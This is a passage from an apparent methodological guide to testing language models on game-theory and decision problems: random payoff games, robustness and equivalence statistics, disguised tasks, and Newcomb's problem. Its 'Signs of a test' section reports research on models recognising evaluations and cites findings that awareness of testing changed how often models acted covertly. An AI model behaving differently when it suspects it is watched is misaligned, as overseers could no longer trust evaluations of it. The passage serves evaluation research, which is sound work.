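A model might also recognise Harmony or a stag hunt and recall the standard answer to that game. Randomly generated payoffs make this less likely, since few of the resulting games have been named or studied.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos generated 48 two-player games with two actions each and whole-number payoffs. They fixed how many games of each kind to include, drew the payoffs at random and calculated every equilibrium exactly. They also randomly assigned the names Circle and Square to the two actions in each game. Each of the four models played 50 rounds against a copy of itself, once under greedy decoding and three times at a temperature of 0.7.

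Play counted as near equilibrium if its distance from the closest equilibrium was at most 0.1. This is the distance between how often each player chose each action and the equilibrium probabilities. If the equilibrium involves no randomising, a player who departs from it in a share x of rounds adds 2x² to the squared distance. Over 50 rounds, if one player never departs from the equilibrium, the other can do so three times and stay within the limit, but a fourth departure raises the distance to 0.113.

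| Model | Games near equilibrium, temperature 0.7 | Games near equilibrium, greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 42% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 17% | 27% |
| Llama-3-8B | 8% | 46% |
| Llama-3-70B | 0% | 4% |

The cut-off is so strict that a model can fail just by trying both actions in the first few rounds. Sampling adds occasional odd choices, which may explain much of the gap between Llama-3-8B's two results. Llama-3-70B did badly in both cases.

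At a temperature of 0.7, Qwen2.5-72B was near equilibrium in all six games where both players had a dominant action and playing it did not leave them both worse off. It was also near equilibrium in 7 of the 12 games where only one player had a dominant action, and in 6 of the 12 with two equilibria that need no randomising. It was not near equilibrium in any of the 12 games where players have to randomise. The model seems to follow payoffs when a simple comparison is enough.

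The other six games were social dilemmas. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos report that the three larger models cooperated in 0 to 39 percent of rounds in these games, but at least 89 percent of the time in every version of the prisoner's dilemma that used the usual action words. Llama-3-8B cooperated 95 percent of the time in one of the six games.

These rates probably count only the rounds in which both copies cooperated. According to the study, Qwen2.5-72B chose the dominant action about 90 percent of the time but cooperated in only 0 to 1 percent of rounds. If each copy cooperated about 10 percent of the time, both would cooperate in the same round roughly 1 percent of the time, which is consistent with both figures. In the dilemma with the 39 percent rate, the distance from equilibrium implies that each copy of Llama-3-70B cooperated in about 56 percent of rounds.

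On this reading, the larger models still cooperated much less than they did with the usual words. But some of their individual rates were as high as the 36 to 52 percent found in the standard prisoner's dilemma when the actions were named Circle and Square, so the random payoffs may have added little to the effect of the new names.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tested random payoffs only under neutral names, so it is unknown whether the words Cooperate and Defect would have led the models to choose Cooperate in those games too. The most informative version of the experiment would use the same 48 games with those words, including games in which the action called Cooperate is plainly worse for both players.

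### Checks that need no familiar original

Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, used random games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The model had to give a probability for every action of both players. They scored each answer by its exploitability, the sum of what each player could gain by switching to the best reply, divided by twice the range of payoffs. A score below 0.10 counted as a success.

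In the tripled version of rock-paper-scissors, if both players choose each action a third of the time, each could gain 2/3 of a point by switching to always playing paper, for instance. The payoffs range from −3 to 3, so the exploitability is (2/3 + 2/3)/12, or about 0.11, and the remembered answer of equal thirds would narrowly fail.

Nie and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on 50 games of each size and kept the best of four answers.

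| Method | Two actions each | Three actions each | Five actions each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 34% | 18% | 2% |
| Equal probabilities | 18% | 4% | 4% |
| Action with the best worst case | 72% | 74% | 28% |
| Qwen3.5-9B after training on solved games | 100% | 97% | 61% |

The model did far worse than the simple rule of picking the action whose worst outcome is least bad. It reportedly answered textbook games perfectly, so Nie and colleagues conclude that it had recalled those answers. The gap is some evidence for this, but the task may also have been harder in other ways. Many textbook games can be answered by naming an action, whereas the test games required two lists of probabilities in a strict format. Under the same rules, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, gave a valid answer only 8 percent of the time.

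They also trained the small model on solved games with two or three actions, then tested it with changes that should not affect the strategy. If the rows and columns of the matrix are reordered, the probabilities should move with them. If every payoff rises by the same amount or doubles, the probabilities should stay the same, for the reasons given in the section on rescaling. The errors on the study's measures were below 0.06 for all three changes.

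An evaluator can run these checks on any game without knowing the right answer, but they measure only stability. A model that gave every action the same probability would show no error on any check, yet that strategy solved only 18 percent of the games with two actions. The small errors are good evidence of calculation here because the trained model also solved 61 percent of games larger than any it had trained on.

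### Putting a number on stability

Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues propose a robustness score that compares a model's choices under two descriptions of the same game. The score runs from 0, when the model never makes the same choice under both descriptions, to 1, when it makes each choice at the same rate under both.

Suppose a model cooperates at rate p under one description and q under another, and let m be the average of the two. The score uses the entropy of a choice, which measures in bits how unpredictable it is:

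H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x).

The robustness score is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sets of choices. The divergence is H(m) − (H(p) + H(q))/2, where p and q are the two choice distributions, m is their average and H is Shannon entropy. With more than two descriptions, the score uses the pair with the largest divergence.

Suppose a model cooperates 80 percent of the time in a story and 40 percent in a bare task, so m is 60 percent. The entropies are 0.722 for the story, 0.971 for the bare task and 0.971 for m. The first two average 0.846, so the divergence is 0.971 − 0.846 = 0.125 and the score is about 0.88, which seems high given that the cooperation rate halved.

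Equal differences between rates can also receive different scores. A change from 50 to 60 percent scores 0.99, while a change from 0 to 10 percent scores 0.95. Readers can't recover the rates from the score, so evaluators should publish both rates alongside it.

Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues applied the score to Lorè and Heydari's experiment, comparing the business story with the friendship story in all four games. They did not have the original data, so they read the cooperation rates off published charts and converted them to counts out of 300. They then shrank the effects by 30 percent to test whether the conclusion would still hold. The last column below reverses the shrinking.

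| Model | Prisoner's dilemma: business, friends | Harmony: business, friends | Published score | Score without shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9%, 32% | 19%, 43% | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4 | 0%, 99% | 100%, 100% | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Llama 2 | 3%, 91% | 86%, 100% | 0.73 | 0.62 |

The shrinking makes every model look steadier than the charts suggest, so it is cautious when testing the claim that the story matters but favors the claim that a model is stable. The published confidence intervals also do not cover mistakes in reading the charts.

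GPT-3.5 has by far the best score, but the same rates show that its choices responded little to the payoffs. Cooperation is dominated in the prisoner's dilemma and dominant in Harmony. In the business story, GPT-3.5 cooperated only about 10 percentage points more often in Harmony than in the prisoner's dilemma, while GPT-4 went from never cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma to always cooperating in Harmony.

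Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues warn against reading the score as a measure of skill, and leave a measure of payoff sensitivity for later work. The simplest such measure is the change in the cooperation rate between the original payoffs and the control, calculated separately for each surface. In the business story, the rate changes by 10 percentage points for GPT-3.5, 100 for GPT-4 and 83 for Llama 2.

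### Showing that two rates are the same

A test with few runs can miss a real effect, yet evaluators often report that a disguise had no effect because they found no statistically significant difference between a model's choices before and after it. Suppose a model cooperates in 10 of 20 runs on the original problem and in 13 of 20 on the disguised version. The difference is not significant, but its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −15 to 45 percentage points, so the disguise may have had no effect or may have nearly doubled the cooperation rate.

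An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the rates differ by enough to matter, and checks whether the data reject it. Before collecting any data, the evaluator chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. With a margin of 5 points, they then test two claims, that the disguise lowers the rate by at least 5 points and that it raises the rate by at least 5 points. If the data reject both at the 5 percent level, the evaluator can conclude that the rates differ by less than 5 points. The same conclusion follows if the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −5 and 5.

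The number of runs needed for each version is approximately

n = 2p(1 − p)(1.645 + 1.282)²/0.05²,

where p is the cooperation rate and the true difference is assumed to be zero. The 1.645 comes from the 5 percent level. The 1.282 comes from requiring an 80 percent chance of success, or power. Both tests have to succeed, so each can fail only 10 percent of the time. With p at 50 percent, n is 0.5 × 8.57/0.0025, or about 1,713 runs per version.

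With that many runs, the standard error of the difference is 1.7 points and the 90 percent interval extends 2.8 points to either side. The measured difference therefore has to be smaller than 2.2 points, which happens 80 percent of the time if the true difference is zero.

| Situation | Runs per version |
|---|---|
| Rates near 50%, margin of 5 points | 1,713 |
| Rates near 10% or 90%, margin of 5 points | About 620 |
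| Rates near 50%, margin of 10 points | About 430 |
| Rates near 50%, margin of 5 points, true difference of 2 points | About 3,400 |

Even with 300 runs per version, Lorè and Heydari's experiment could show that two versions have equivalent rates only to within about 12 percentage points when the rates are near 50 percent. The newer studies used three to five games per version, which is far too few to show equivalence.

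These figures assume independent runs, so a fifty-round game counts only once, and repeated answers to one prompt under greedy decoding add nothing.

Detecting a response to the payoffs usually takes far fewer runs than showing that a choice is stable, because the expected change is large. An evaluator needs about 21 runs per version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 30 to 70 percent. It therefore makes sense to run the payoff-changing control first. If the model's choice doesn't respond to the payoffs, there is little point in collecting thousands of answers to test its stability.

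## What the changes cost

Disguising a problem may change a model's choice even if the model never relied on memory. The new text can be harder to follow, and working through it can take several times as many tokens. It may also look more like a test. An evaluator who overlooks these effects can mistake the changed choice for evidence that the model had been recalling a standard answer.

### Lost recall or harder text

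The clearest measurements come from games with formal rules, where a program can calculate the right answer. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk, 2026) tested four models on 35 games, including chess and checkers, with the rules written in a logical notation called Game Description Language. To measure the effect of a disguise, the researchers gave the models a game's rules and five rounds of moves, then asked them to list every fact that held in the resulting position.

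The disguise replaced all the names in the rules except the notation's keywords. The new names were placeholders such as term1, unrelated nouns such as "chair", or random strings of five to eight letters and digits. The table shows how often each model got the whole position right.

| Names in the rules | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS 120B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.4% | 59.1% | 38.9% | 13.3% |
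| Random strings | 64.3% | 41.1% | 7.9% | 5.9% |
| Placeholders | 58.3% | 42.7% | 8.3% | 1.0% |
| Unrelated nouns | 52.3% | 31.3% | 1.4% | 0.1% |

Świechowski and colleagues call the drop mild, but GPT-OSS 120B fell from 38.9 percent to 8.3 percent at best. The description fits Gemini 2.5 Pro better. On a measure that gives partial credit, Gemini scored slightly higher with random strings than with the original names (0.90 against 0.87), so many of its extra errors were probably small.

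Unrelated nouns gave the worst results for every model, perhaps because their everyday meanings interfered. Random strings did fairly well here, although Claude Opus 4.8 had solved no episodes of the vault game with them. In *Large Language Models are In-Context Semantic Reasoners rather than Symbolic Reasoners* (2023), ChatGPT also reasoned worse with garbled names than with short ones such as r1. The best names evidently depend on the task and the model, so evaluators should test candidate names on their own prompt.

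The drop in performance also grows with the length of the task. With placeholders, Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate was 8.9 percentage points lower after one round of moves and 18.1 points lower after ten. A one-shot prisoner's dilemma has only four outcomes to keep track of, so the drop should be smaller than in most of these games.

These drops could occur because the model can no longer recall relevant knowledge or because the text is harder to follow. A model that sees the names of chess pieces can use what it knows about chess, but meaningful names are also easier to tell apart. Prior knowledge can even cause errors. In one game about farmers, a mistake in the rules makes players lose their other goods whenever they buy or grow something. The Gemini models let players keep those goods, as common sense would suggest, and so got the position wrong.

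In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) used Blocksworld, a planning task in which the model lists the steps for stacking blocks in a required arrangement. They renamed a growing share of the terms that describe the blocks, such as "on" and "clear", without changing the solutions. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5 percent with the original terms to 40 percent when all of them were renamed. The model never refused to answer. The additional failures were badly formed steps and steps that the rules did not allow at that point. These errors look more like trouble following the text than failure to recall a memorized solution.

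### Mystery Blocksworld and its successors

For several years, researchers have used a disguised version of this task, Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps the structure of Blocksworld but gives its actions and relations uninformative names. According to *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), early models solved at most a few percent of its problems. OpenAI's o1, one of the first models trained to reason at length, solved 97.8 percent of the ordinary problems and 52.8 percent of the disguised ones. Because the published disguise might have entered the training data, the researchers also made a new one from random strings. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) reports that o1-preview solved 37.3 percent of those problems.

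Later models' performance drops much less. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, wrote 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight planning domains, and replaced every name with a random string.

| Model | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random strings | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 41% |
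| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 6% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning offers a rough way to check whether disguising tasks lowers scores by preventing recall or by making the text harder to work with. In the disguised tasks, the model consistently identified four of the domains, including Blocksworld, and never identified the other four. If failing to recognise the domain caused the drop, it should appear mainly in the four unidentified domains. But the number of solved tasks fell by seven in both groups, from 104 to 97 in the identified domains and from 141 to 134 in the others. Harder text is therefore the more likely explanation for this model, though the numbers are small. In Transport, one of the identified domains, it solved four more tasks with random strings than with ordinary names.

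### Comparing models with people

An evaluator can estimate the added difficulty by giving both versions to people who don't already know the problem. Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this in *LingOly-TOO* with puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a school competition. Each puzzle gives examples of an unfamiliar language with translations, and the solver must work out the grammar. The researchers swapped letters and letter combinations to make the language unrecognisable while keeping the patterns needed for the solution. The highest model score fell from about 59 to 48 percent.

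The researchers then gave 172 people one puzzle each from a set of six relatively easy ones, in either the original or the altered spelling. With the altered spelling, the average score fell from 21.7 to 16 percent for the people and from 27.8 to 15 percent for the models. If the altered spelling was equally hard for both, that difficulty would account for about 6 points of the models' 13-point drop, and being unable to use their knowledge of the languages would account for the other 7.

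This split is very uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop among people runs from about zero to 12 points, and only half of them scored above chance. The study's main text also gives a smaller drop for the models on the same six puzzles, of 8.6 points overall and only 5.8 for the reasoning models. For those models, harder text could explain the whole drop. Khouja and colleagues warn against attributing all of it to lost knowledge.

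The drop was similar on five puzzles that had not yet appeared online, so memorised answers were not the main cause. Unusual spellings can also break into unhelpful tokens, but splitting the words into single letters did not improve the scores of Aya-23-35B, the only model tested this way in the main experiment.

Having people compare two versions is a weaker check than having them solve both, because two questions can have the same meaning and answer without being equally easy to read. For *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover* (2026), two computer science students checked that the original and disguised logic questions were equivalent. The models' scores still fell by 41 to 49 percent on average, relative to their original scores.

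Unpublished problems avoid the drawbacks of scrambling. In *The IOL-AI Challenge*, Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues tested models on unseen puzzles from the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad. Members of the Olympiad's jury graded the answers by the rules they use for human contestants. Randomly generated games are the closest equivalent for decision problems, but they cannot show how a model handles the prisoner's dilemma in particular.

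### A separate comprehension check

Even without human participants, an evaluator can test whether a model has understood the prompt. *Nicer Than Humans* introduced a set of questions for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, covering the rules, the history and the current totals. *Indirect tipping* (2026) used the same kind of questions on four models, with 100 randomly generated prompts for each. These are some of the shares of correct answers:

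| Question | Phi | Qwen | DeepSeek | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does a player get for a given pair of actions? | 100% | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| What did a player do in a given round? | 98% | 95% | 100% | 95% |
| How often has a player chosen a given action? | 97% | 76% | 93% | 68% |
| What is a player's total so far? | 100% | 100% | 100% | 82% |

Qwen always got the payoffs right but miscounted past actions about a quarter of the time. A model like this could choose sensibly in a one-shot game and still misjudge how cooperative its opponent has been in a repeated game.

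For a one-shot game with the actions K and V, the evaluator can ask the model about all four outcomes, for example, "If you pick V and the other player picks K, how many points do you get?" A model that gets each payoff right 82 percent of the time, with independent errors, gets all four right only 45 percent of the time. The errors may also fall mostly on one outcome, so the evaluator should report accuracy for each outcome separately.

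It is best to ask comprehension questions, like questions about recognition, in new sessions that contain the same prompt. The evaluator then reports comprehension and choices separately. If cooperation falls from 90 to 50 percent after a disguise but the share of correct payoff answers only falls from 98 to 96 percent, misreading can explain little of the drop in cooperation. If the share of correct answers instead falls to 70 percent, the evaluator should simplify the text and rerun the test.

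The check works better with unusual payoffs, because a model can answer from memory when the numbers are 5, 3, 1 and 0. Wrong answers that match the familiar problem, as some of GPT-4o's did when Ong flipped the payoffs, suggest recall rather than difficulty with the text, so the evaluator should count them separately.

### Longer reasoning and token limits

Models often write much more on disguised problems. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026), GPT-4.1 used 556 tokens on ordinary Blocksworld and solved 92 percent of the puzzles. On a disguised version, it used 3,837 tokens and solved 18 percent. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, did much better on the disguised puzzles, but its successful answers typically took 15,000 to 20,000 tokens. In the tic-tac-toe experiment, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite used about four times as many tokens per move with the river story as in the ordinary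 game.

Evaluators usually limit how many tokens a model can write, and a limit high enough for the original problem can cut off answers to the disguised one. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes reached its limit on the tasks with random strings, even though that limit was 65,536 tokens.

A reply that stops early can also cause the wrong choice to be recorded. Suppose the program takes the last action name in the reply as the model's answer, and the reply breaks off after "V would give me 5 points if the other player picks K". The program would record K, although the model had not chosen yet and seemed to favor V.

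Leaving out the unfinished replies can skew the results, because those runs may have been especially hard for the model. Suppose 20 of 100 replies are unfinished and the model cooperates in 48 of the other 80. The cooperation rate is 60 percent among finished replies, but across all 100 runs it could be from 48 to 68 percent.

The simplest remedy is to try the longest version first, set the length limit well above the longest reply, and use the same limit for every version. The evaluator should also report the share of replies that reached the limit and the typical reply length for each version.

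This makes testing more expensive. If a disguised version needs four times as many tokens as the original, running both versions equally often costs five times as much as running the original alone, and each further disguised version adds to the cost. Asking for one-word answers would be cheaper, but it can change a model's choice, as it did for Llama-3-70B.

### Signs of a test

A prompt about choosing Circle or Square for points is unlike most things that people ask a chatbot. The model may conclude that someone is testing it, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and choose differently as a result. It might suspect a test without knowing which game it is playing. Conversely, a model that helps a student with homework on the prisoner's dilemma recognises the game but has no reason to suspect a test.

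Several features can reveal to a model that it is being tested. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) summarises a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, which points to the vocabulary of evaluation, tools for submitting answers and unusually formal exchanges. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) adds rigid formats, such as multiple choice, and memories of published tests. Renaming the actions and dropping the story can therefore remove a link to published experiments but also make the prompt look more like an exam question.

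In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute distinguishes between measuring unprompted awareness, where the model mentions a test of its own accord, and prompted awareness, which is its ability to tell tests from real use when asked. The institute adds that some awareness may be unavoidable, because a model could reasonably find certain tasks suspicious however they are worded. A payoff matrix with no apparent purpose is probably one such task.

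Models seldom mention being tested unless asked, at least in some settings. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) used a judge to look for such remarks in the reasoning of 15 models, and for 11 of them the rate stayed below 5 percent in every condition. The prompts contained hints about preferred answers and were not disguised games, so the rate could be higher for a bare payoff matrix.

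A model may also distinguish tests from real use without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained probes on the internal activity of six models. Given a random test prompt and a random prompt from real use, the probes at each model's best layer ranked the test prompt as more test-like more than 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

But such probes may detect only the layout. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B to separate benchmark questions from ordinary requests, then rewrote the ordinary requests as benchmark questions. The probe labelled 94.5 percent of the rewritten requests as tests. Making requests more formal without changing their layout had almost no effect. When Devbunova trained a new probe on both kinds of content in both layouts, the error rate fell to 7.2 percent.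 Even this probe may have learned to distinguish between the collections the texts came from, rather than between tests and real use.

The evidence is mixed on whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* reports that Schoen and colleagues found that adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly. Knecht and colleagues found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. It is unclear which result better predicts cooperation in a game.

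Evaluators can measure both whether a model recognizes a familiar problem and whether it is aware of being tested, but they need to score the two separately. The scoring guide in *Value Leakage* (2026) counts a remark such as "this seems like an artificial scenario" as a sign of awareness, but a model could say that about almost any payoff matrix. For disguised games, it is more useful to record separately whether the model names a familiar problem, calls the situation artificial or says it is being tested. *Propensity Inference* (2026) limits this kind of analysis to models whose reasoning was consistently available.

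The original prompt may look as much like a test as the disguised one. If the model suspects a test equally often in both, that suspicion is unlikely to explain a difference in its choices, but both sets of choices may still differ from those it would make in real use. To check for this, an evaluator could present the familiar and disguised problems both as exam-like prompts and as prompts worded like those of real users, adapting the design of *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025), which compares these two styles.

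### Behaviour that familiar words cause

Suppose a company uses an agent to negotiate with suppliers. The agent's instructions and the messages it receives will contain words such as "cooperate", "partner" and "fair". If those words make it more willing to compromise, a test that replaces them with "K" and "V" won't show how it will behave at work. The three larger models that Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tested cooperated far more often with the usual action words than with "Circle" and "Square", and the company might reasonably consider the higher rate the better forecast.

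*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) notes that studies using models in place of human participants raise the broader question of what a model's behaviour in an economic game is evidence of. The answer depends partly on the wording. A test with the game's usual name and action words shows how the model behaves when it meets them, which is a good reason not to use only disguised problems. A disguised version helps to show whether the model would behave the same way without those words.

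Current studies use both named and disguised games. *Skill Issue* (2026) tests whether models are equally skilled in different languages. Its players exchange messages and then answer Cooperate or Defect in a game that the prompt names. This is a sensible way to measure how models handle the well-known game, but "cooperate" may have different associations in each language, which could affect the comparison. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* copies the instructions of an experiment on people but leaves out the game's name and the prison story, so that recognizing the game doesn't bias the models.

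Even if the objection holds, results from a textbook prompt may not predict how a model will behave in use, because people use "cooperate" in many ways. A suspect who cooperates with the police is defecting in the prisoner's dilemma. Two firms that cooperate on prices may be breaking the law. A model that picks Cooperate in a payoff matrix might behave quite differently in these situations, so a company that wants a forecast should test prompts like the ones its agent will receive.

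| Claim | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|
| The model cooperates when the prompt uses the familiar name and words | The familiar version |
| The familiar words cause the cooperation | Two versions that differ only in those words |
| The model's choices follow the payoffs | Familiar and disguised versions, each with original and changed payoffs |
| The model cooperates in a wider group of situations | Many settings drawn from that group |
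| The company's agent will cooperate with suppliers | Prompts like those the agent will receive |

The company may need to support more than one of these claims. A supplier could describe a bad deal as cooperation, and an agent that responds to the word might accept the deal. The company can test for this by presenting the original deal and a worse one with the same supplier message, then repeating both in neutral wording. If the agent turns down the worse deal only when the wording is neutral, the supplier's language is probably overriding the payoffs.

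## Worked example: disguising Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick introduced Newcomb's problem in print in 1969. In front of you are an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take the closed box alone or take both. Beforehand, a predictor who is almost always right put the million in the closed box only if they expected you to take only that box. Nothing you do now can change the contents.

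Evidential decision theory judges a choice by what you should expect once you learn you have made it. Taking only the closed box is strong evidence that the million is inside, so the theory favours taking one box (one-boxing). Causal decision theory counts only what the choice causes. Your choice can't affect the contents, and taking both boxes always gets you $1,000 more, so the theory favours taking both (two-boxing). According to *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, 31 percent of 1,071 philosophers favoured one box and 39 percent favoured two. Among 48 decision theorists, the shares were 21 and 73 percent. A model could therefore have learned either answer from its training text.

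### What models choose

In December 2024 Oesterheld and colleagues published a dataset of Newcomb-like questions, now called DTBench. According to Epoch AI, it has 407 questions with objectively correct answers and 130 about a model's own attitudes, such as whether it recommends one-boxing. In the original study, models that reasoned better about decision theory were also more likely to one-box. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic found a similar pattern when it tested Claude Opus 4.7.

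Current models do well on questions about the standard analyses. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report that Claude Fable 5 answered 98 percent of 407 questions correctly, compared with the 40 percent expected from guessing.

The attitude questions are harder to interpret. One of them, quoted in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, asks whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer that her program will produce an agent that leans towards causal decision theory. Opus 4.7 said no all four times, which counts as a causal answer. But a model could say no just because it thinks the programmer doesn't need a warning.

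When people ask about the problem by name, models tend to one-box. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* (2025) asked several models whether they would one-box or two-box, without stating any amounts or the predictor's accuracy. All of them chose one box, and o4-mini described the predictor as more than 99 percent reliable, a detail that must have come from memory. In early 2026, *Every Major LLM Is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* put a similar question to seven newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, and they all chose one box too.

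Both tests were informal and relied on very few answers per model. In *Kimi Likes Causal Decision Theory More After RL*, Kimi K2.6 answered one DTBench question about 1,000 times and gave the causal answer 11.8 percent of the time. Someone who asked only once would probably not have seen that answer.

### When the numbers favour one box

Let M be the possible prize, K the sure amount and p the probability that the prediction is right, whichever choice you make. The expected amounts, given each choice, are:

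- Closed box alone: pM
- Both boxes: (1 − p)M + K

The closed box alone is worth more when pM > (1 − p)M + K, which simplifies to

p > 1/2 + K/(2M).

For the classic amounts, the threshold is 0.5005, so a predictor barely better than a coin toss is enough. For a prize of $300 and a sure $100, it is 0.667. If the predictor is right 60 percent of the time, taking one box has an expected value of $600,000 with the classic amounts, and taking both has an expected value of $401,000. With the small amounts, the expected values are $180 for one box and $220 for both, so evidential decision theory favours taking both.

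The threshold depends only on the ratio of M to K, so multiplying both by the same number leaves it unchanged. Adding the same amount to each box changes the ratio, and anyone who takes both boxes receives the addition twice. An evaluator who wants to add a constant should instead describe it as a fee that the player receives whatever they choose.

The formula also assumes that the predictor is equally accurate about people who take one box and people who take both. Suppose 95 percent of people take one box, and the predictor always predicts one box. The predictor is right 95 percent of the time but wrong about everyone who takes both. The closed box then always contains the million, and both theories favour taking both boxes. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, therefore defines accuracy separately for each group, and the prompt should do the same.

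The early 2026 test also asked whether the models would change their answers if the prize were only $1,001, which raises the accuracy threshold for taking one box to 0.9995. DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 switched to taking both boxes. DeepSeek assumed a predictor that was right 99 percent of the time and calculated the threshold correctly. Grok 4 calculated that one box was worth about $990 and both about $1,010, but still chose one box.

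Grok's answer clearly didn't match its own calculation. The other models that kept to one box may have had a better reason, because the question didn't state the predictor's accuracy, and one box still pays a dollar more if the predictor is perfect. Each model had also just defended one-boxing in the same conversation, which may have influenced its answer.

The ratio matters for another reason, which Brian Tomasik raised in a comment quoted in the same post. Someone who is unsure which theory is right may one-box because the possible loss from two-boxing is much larger than the possible loss from one-boxing. With the classic amounts and 99 percent accuracy, two-boxing costs $979,000 on the evidential view, while one-boxing costs $1,000 on the causal view. If they weight each loss by the probability that the theory behind it is right, they should one-box even if they give the evidential theory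 a probability of only about 0.1 percent. With $300 and $100, they would need to give it about 34 percent. A model may therefore one-box with the classic amounts even if it gives evidential decision theory a low probability.

### The prompt before and after

The undisguised prompt might read:

> You are visiting a laboratory. In front of you are an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box. Yesterday a predictor studied records of your past decisions and predicted what you would do today. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the closed box if the prediction was that you would take only that box, and left it empty if the prediction was that you would take both. The predictor has been right for 99 percent of the people who took only the closed box and 99 percent of those who took both. Nothing can change the contents now. You will face this choice only once, it affects no one else, and each extra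 dollar is worth the same to you. You want as much money as you can get. Reply ONE to take only the closed box or TWO to take both.

Many of these details follow Neal's list of conditions for a genuine Newcomb problem. Without them, for example, a visitor might expect to play again and take one box to build a reputation, or might care about the predictor's money and leave some behind.

The prompt has the predictor study records because the method of prediction can change the answer. If the predictor instead simulates the visitor's thoughts, the person deciding may be the simulation, and their choice would then determine what goes into the box. Neal argues that causal decision theory also favours one box in that case. A language model could easily respond as if someone were running a copy of it, so the prompt gives it the role of a human visitor.

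The evaluator can now make the four changes in turn:

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Names | Reply ONE to take only the closed box or TWO to take both. | Reply H to take only the closed box or Q to take both. |
| Order | Reply H to take only the closed box or Q to take both. | Reply Q to take both boxes or H to take only the closed box. |
| Amounts | $1,000 and $1,000,000 | $7,000 and $7,000,000 |
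| Setting | A visitor chooses between boxes | A manager chooses between power sources |

"One-box" and "two-box" are more familiar names than ONE and TWO, but the experiment below uses every set of names in both settings, and these would make no sense in the story without boxes. The new letters should each stand for one-boxing equally often (counterbalancing). The order of the options also has to change in the sentences about the prediction and the predictor's accuracy. The new amounts are less familiar, but the prize is still 1,000 times the sure amount, and that ratio remains a cue to Newcomb's problem.

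After all four changes, the prompt reads:

> You manage a factory on its last day before it closes. Running the factory's own generator will add $7,000 to today's profit, and a public power line may supply more power. Yesterday the grid operator studied records of your past decisions and predicted what you would do today. If it predicted that you would use both sources, it reserved no line power for you. If it predicted that you would use only the line, it reserved enough to earn you $7,000,000. The operator has been right about 99 percent of the managers who used both sources and 99 percent of those who used only the line. Nothing can change the reservation now. You will face this choice only once, it affects no one else, and each extra dollar is worth the same to you. You want as much money as you can get. Reply Q to use both sources or H to use only the line.

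A grid operator has an ordinary reason to save power for factories that will depend on it, so the prediction fits the story. The sentence about the reservation matters more here than in the laboratory, because a reader might expect the operator to cut the power if it saw the generator running. The story still isn't neutral, because running a backup generator seems prudent, and that could make a model more likely to use both sources.

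### Why a medical story changes the problem

An evaluator might instead try a well-known medical problem, the smoking lesion. A gene makes people likely to smoke and to get cancer, but smoking itself does no harm. You would enjoy smoking and must decide whether to do it.

The payoffs match those of Newcomb's problem. Avoiding cancer corresponds to the million, and the pleasure of smoking corresponds to the extra $1,000. In both cases your choice is correlated with something that it can't affect. Gibbard and Harper argued in 1978 that a rational person must either one-box and refrain from smoking or two-box and smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares argue instead in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) that you should one-box and smoke.

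The two problems differ in what the choice is evidence of. Suppose the gene works by causing a craving, which everyone with the gene feels and no one else does. If you feel the craving, you already know you have the gene, and refusing a cigarette is no evidence that you don't. Even an evidential reasoner can then smoke. Philosophers call this argument the tickle defence. In Newcomb's problem, no such feeling reveals what is in the box. One of Neal's conditions is that nothing you know while deliberating, including your own inclinations, changes how likely the prediction is to be right, given your choice.

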